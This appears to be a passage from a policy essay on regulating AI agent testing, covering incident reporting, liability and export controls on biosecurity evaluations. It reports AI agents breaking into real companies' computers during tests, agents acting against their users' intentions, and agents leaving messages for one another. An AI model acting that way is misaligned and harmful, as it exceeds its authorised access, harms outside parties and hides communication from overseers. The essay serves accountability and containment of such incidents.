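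One of his questions was whether Anthropic could confirm that its three known incidents were the only ones. A fourth then came to light. Anthropic had told him that the earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. The fourth was older and had gone unnoticed for longer.

Casar also pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-ins. He was right, but the company could meet his objection by showing the logs to an inspector bound to secrecy, which would be less risky than publishing them. An individual member of Congress can't order such an inspection, and Casar could only set a deadline of 15 September.

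A reporting law would work better if it covered any unauthorised action against outsiders during a test or training run, whether or not anyone was injured. The tester should tell the victim first, then a public body that can compare incidents across companies. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 cases, from several developers that had agreed to take part, in which agents acted against their users' intentions. A common register might have helped AISI learn from OpenAI's problem with agents leaving messages for one another before AISI ran its own test in late July.

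### Liability

If a test damages a third party and the tester does not offer to pay, the victim normally has to sue to recover the cost. Computer-misuse laws are not much help, because they are aimed at people who break in deliberately. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, the offender must know that the access is unauthorised.

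An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person or company had the necessary intention or knowledge. The available evidence suggests that staff at all three organisations meant the agents to attack simulated targets. Some of the agents wrote, correctly, that they were attacking a real company, but the law doesn't treat an agent's reasoning as its developer's intention. An employee who knowingly carried out the same intrusion would probably have committed a crime, but it isn't clear that anyone did so here.

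This defence weakens with repetition. Staff who watch an agent attack a stranger and let it continue know much more than staff who find out months later. A company that repeats a set-up after it has led to a break-in may be reckless. But recklessness doesn't prove that anyone meant to break in, so a prosecution could still fail.

A victim could instead sue for negligence, arguing that the tester failed to take reasonable care. This is more promising, since a simple check would have revealed Anthropic's mistake. Courts might also use the voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA as evidence of what reasonable care involves, which would give those practices some legal force. But courts in many places are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and the cost of investigating a break-in and replacing passwords may count as such a loss.

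SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would fill much of the gap, because victims would no longer need to show that anyone intended the attack. It would also give developers a reason to spend money on containment before the test, when that spending is most effective.

Deciding who should pay is harder when several organisations run a test together. Anthropic and Irregular, for instance, both contributed to the mistake about the internet connection. Making the developer pay for everything would be simple for victims, but it would give an outside tester less reason to be careful. A better arrangement would let the victim recover the full amount from any organisation that helped to run the test, and the organisations would then divide the bill by contract. Small testing companies would need insurance, since one bad incident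 could cost more than they own.

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm is what would give a developer's other duties real consequences. It criticises the federal blueprint for stating liability as a single principle without turning it into a workable standard. The details of liability also affect reporting, because a company that expects a lawsuit for every break-in it finds in its old transcripts might not look for them. The law should therefore punish a tester much more severely for concealing an incident than for one it promptly reports.

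### When the law gets in the way

Legal control can also stop useful tests. US export controls, which exist partly to keep other countries and terrorists from getting biological weapons, may apply to tests meant to prevent such weapons. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that a company can risk breaking these rules even if it tests a model in good faith and entirely inside the United States.

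The main difficulty is the "deemed export" rule. If someone in the United States gives controlled information to a foreign national, the law treats it as an export to the recipient's country, even if the two work in the same office. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals. A Canadian who designs questions about making ricin, or a British employee who reads a report on what the model revealed about anthrax, could therefore need a licence.

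Two sets of rules may apply:

- **The Commerce Department's rules** cover information with both civilian and military uses, such as proprietary knowledge of how to produce certain pathogens and toxins. Companies can share some of this without a licence with people from the 43 members of the Australia Group, an association that tries to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons.
- **The State Department's rules** cover biological agents designed or modified for military use. These are stricter, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't extend to information about biological agents.

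Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, but this exclusion usually doesn't apply to a company's confidential test results. A model trained only on public data may also combine that data into something new that the rules cover.

A first licence can take a month or more, and companies often want to finish an evaluation in a few weeks. They can delay the release, exclude foreign experts or take the legal risk. Some may test less. A separate rule forbids Americans from knowingly providing services that may assist the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule shouldn't apply to safety testing, but without official guidance, researchers may worry that they could go to prison for testing a model. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing"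 and asked for general permission to run such tests.

Under the proposal, the two departments would first issue guidance confirming that genuine safety evaluations don't break the rule on assisting weapons development, and promise faster decisions on licences. They would then create narrow exceptions that let approved organisations work with foreign specialists without a new licence each time. To qualify, an organisation might have to screen its staff, keep records for the government, accept audits and share information only with people from low-risk countries.

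Both departments can already issue licences that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named people, which solves part of the problem. A large developer that tests models regularly could apply well before the next one is ready. These licences are less useful to a small tester or to a company that needs a particular expert at short notice. Bloomfield and colleagues also see some value in the controls, since a released model might break the law by giving controlled information to foreign users. That gives developers another reason to test before release.

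The proposed exceptions therefore seem right, provided that they cover sharing information with approved colleagues and not harm to outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists has similarly proposed a legal safe harbour for independent research on generative AI platforms. Such protections remove penalties for examining a system, but they shouldn't excuse a tester whose agent breaks into someone else's computer. Their conditions could include the containment rules that the bills in Congress mostly leave out.
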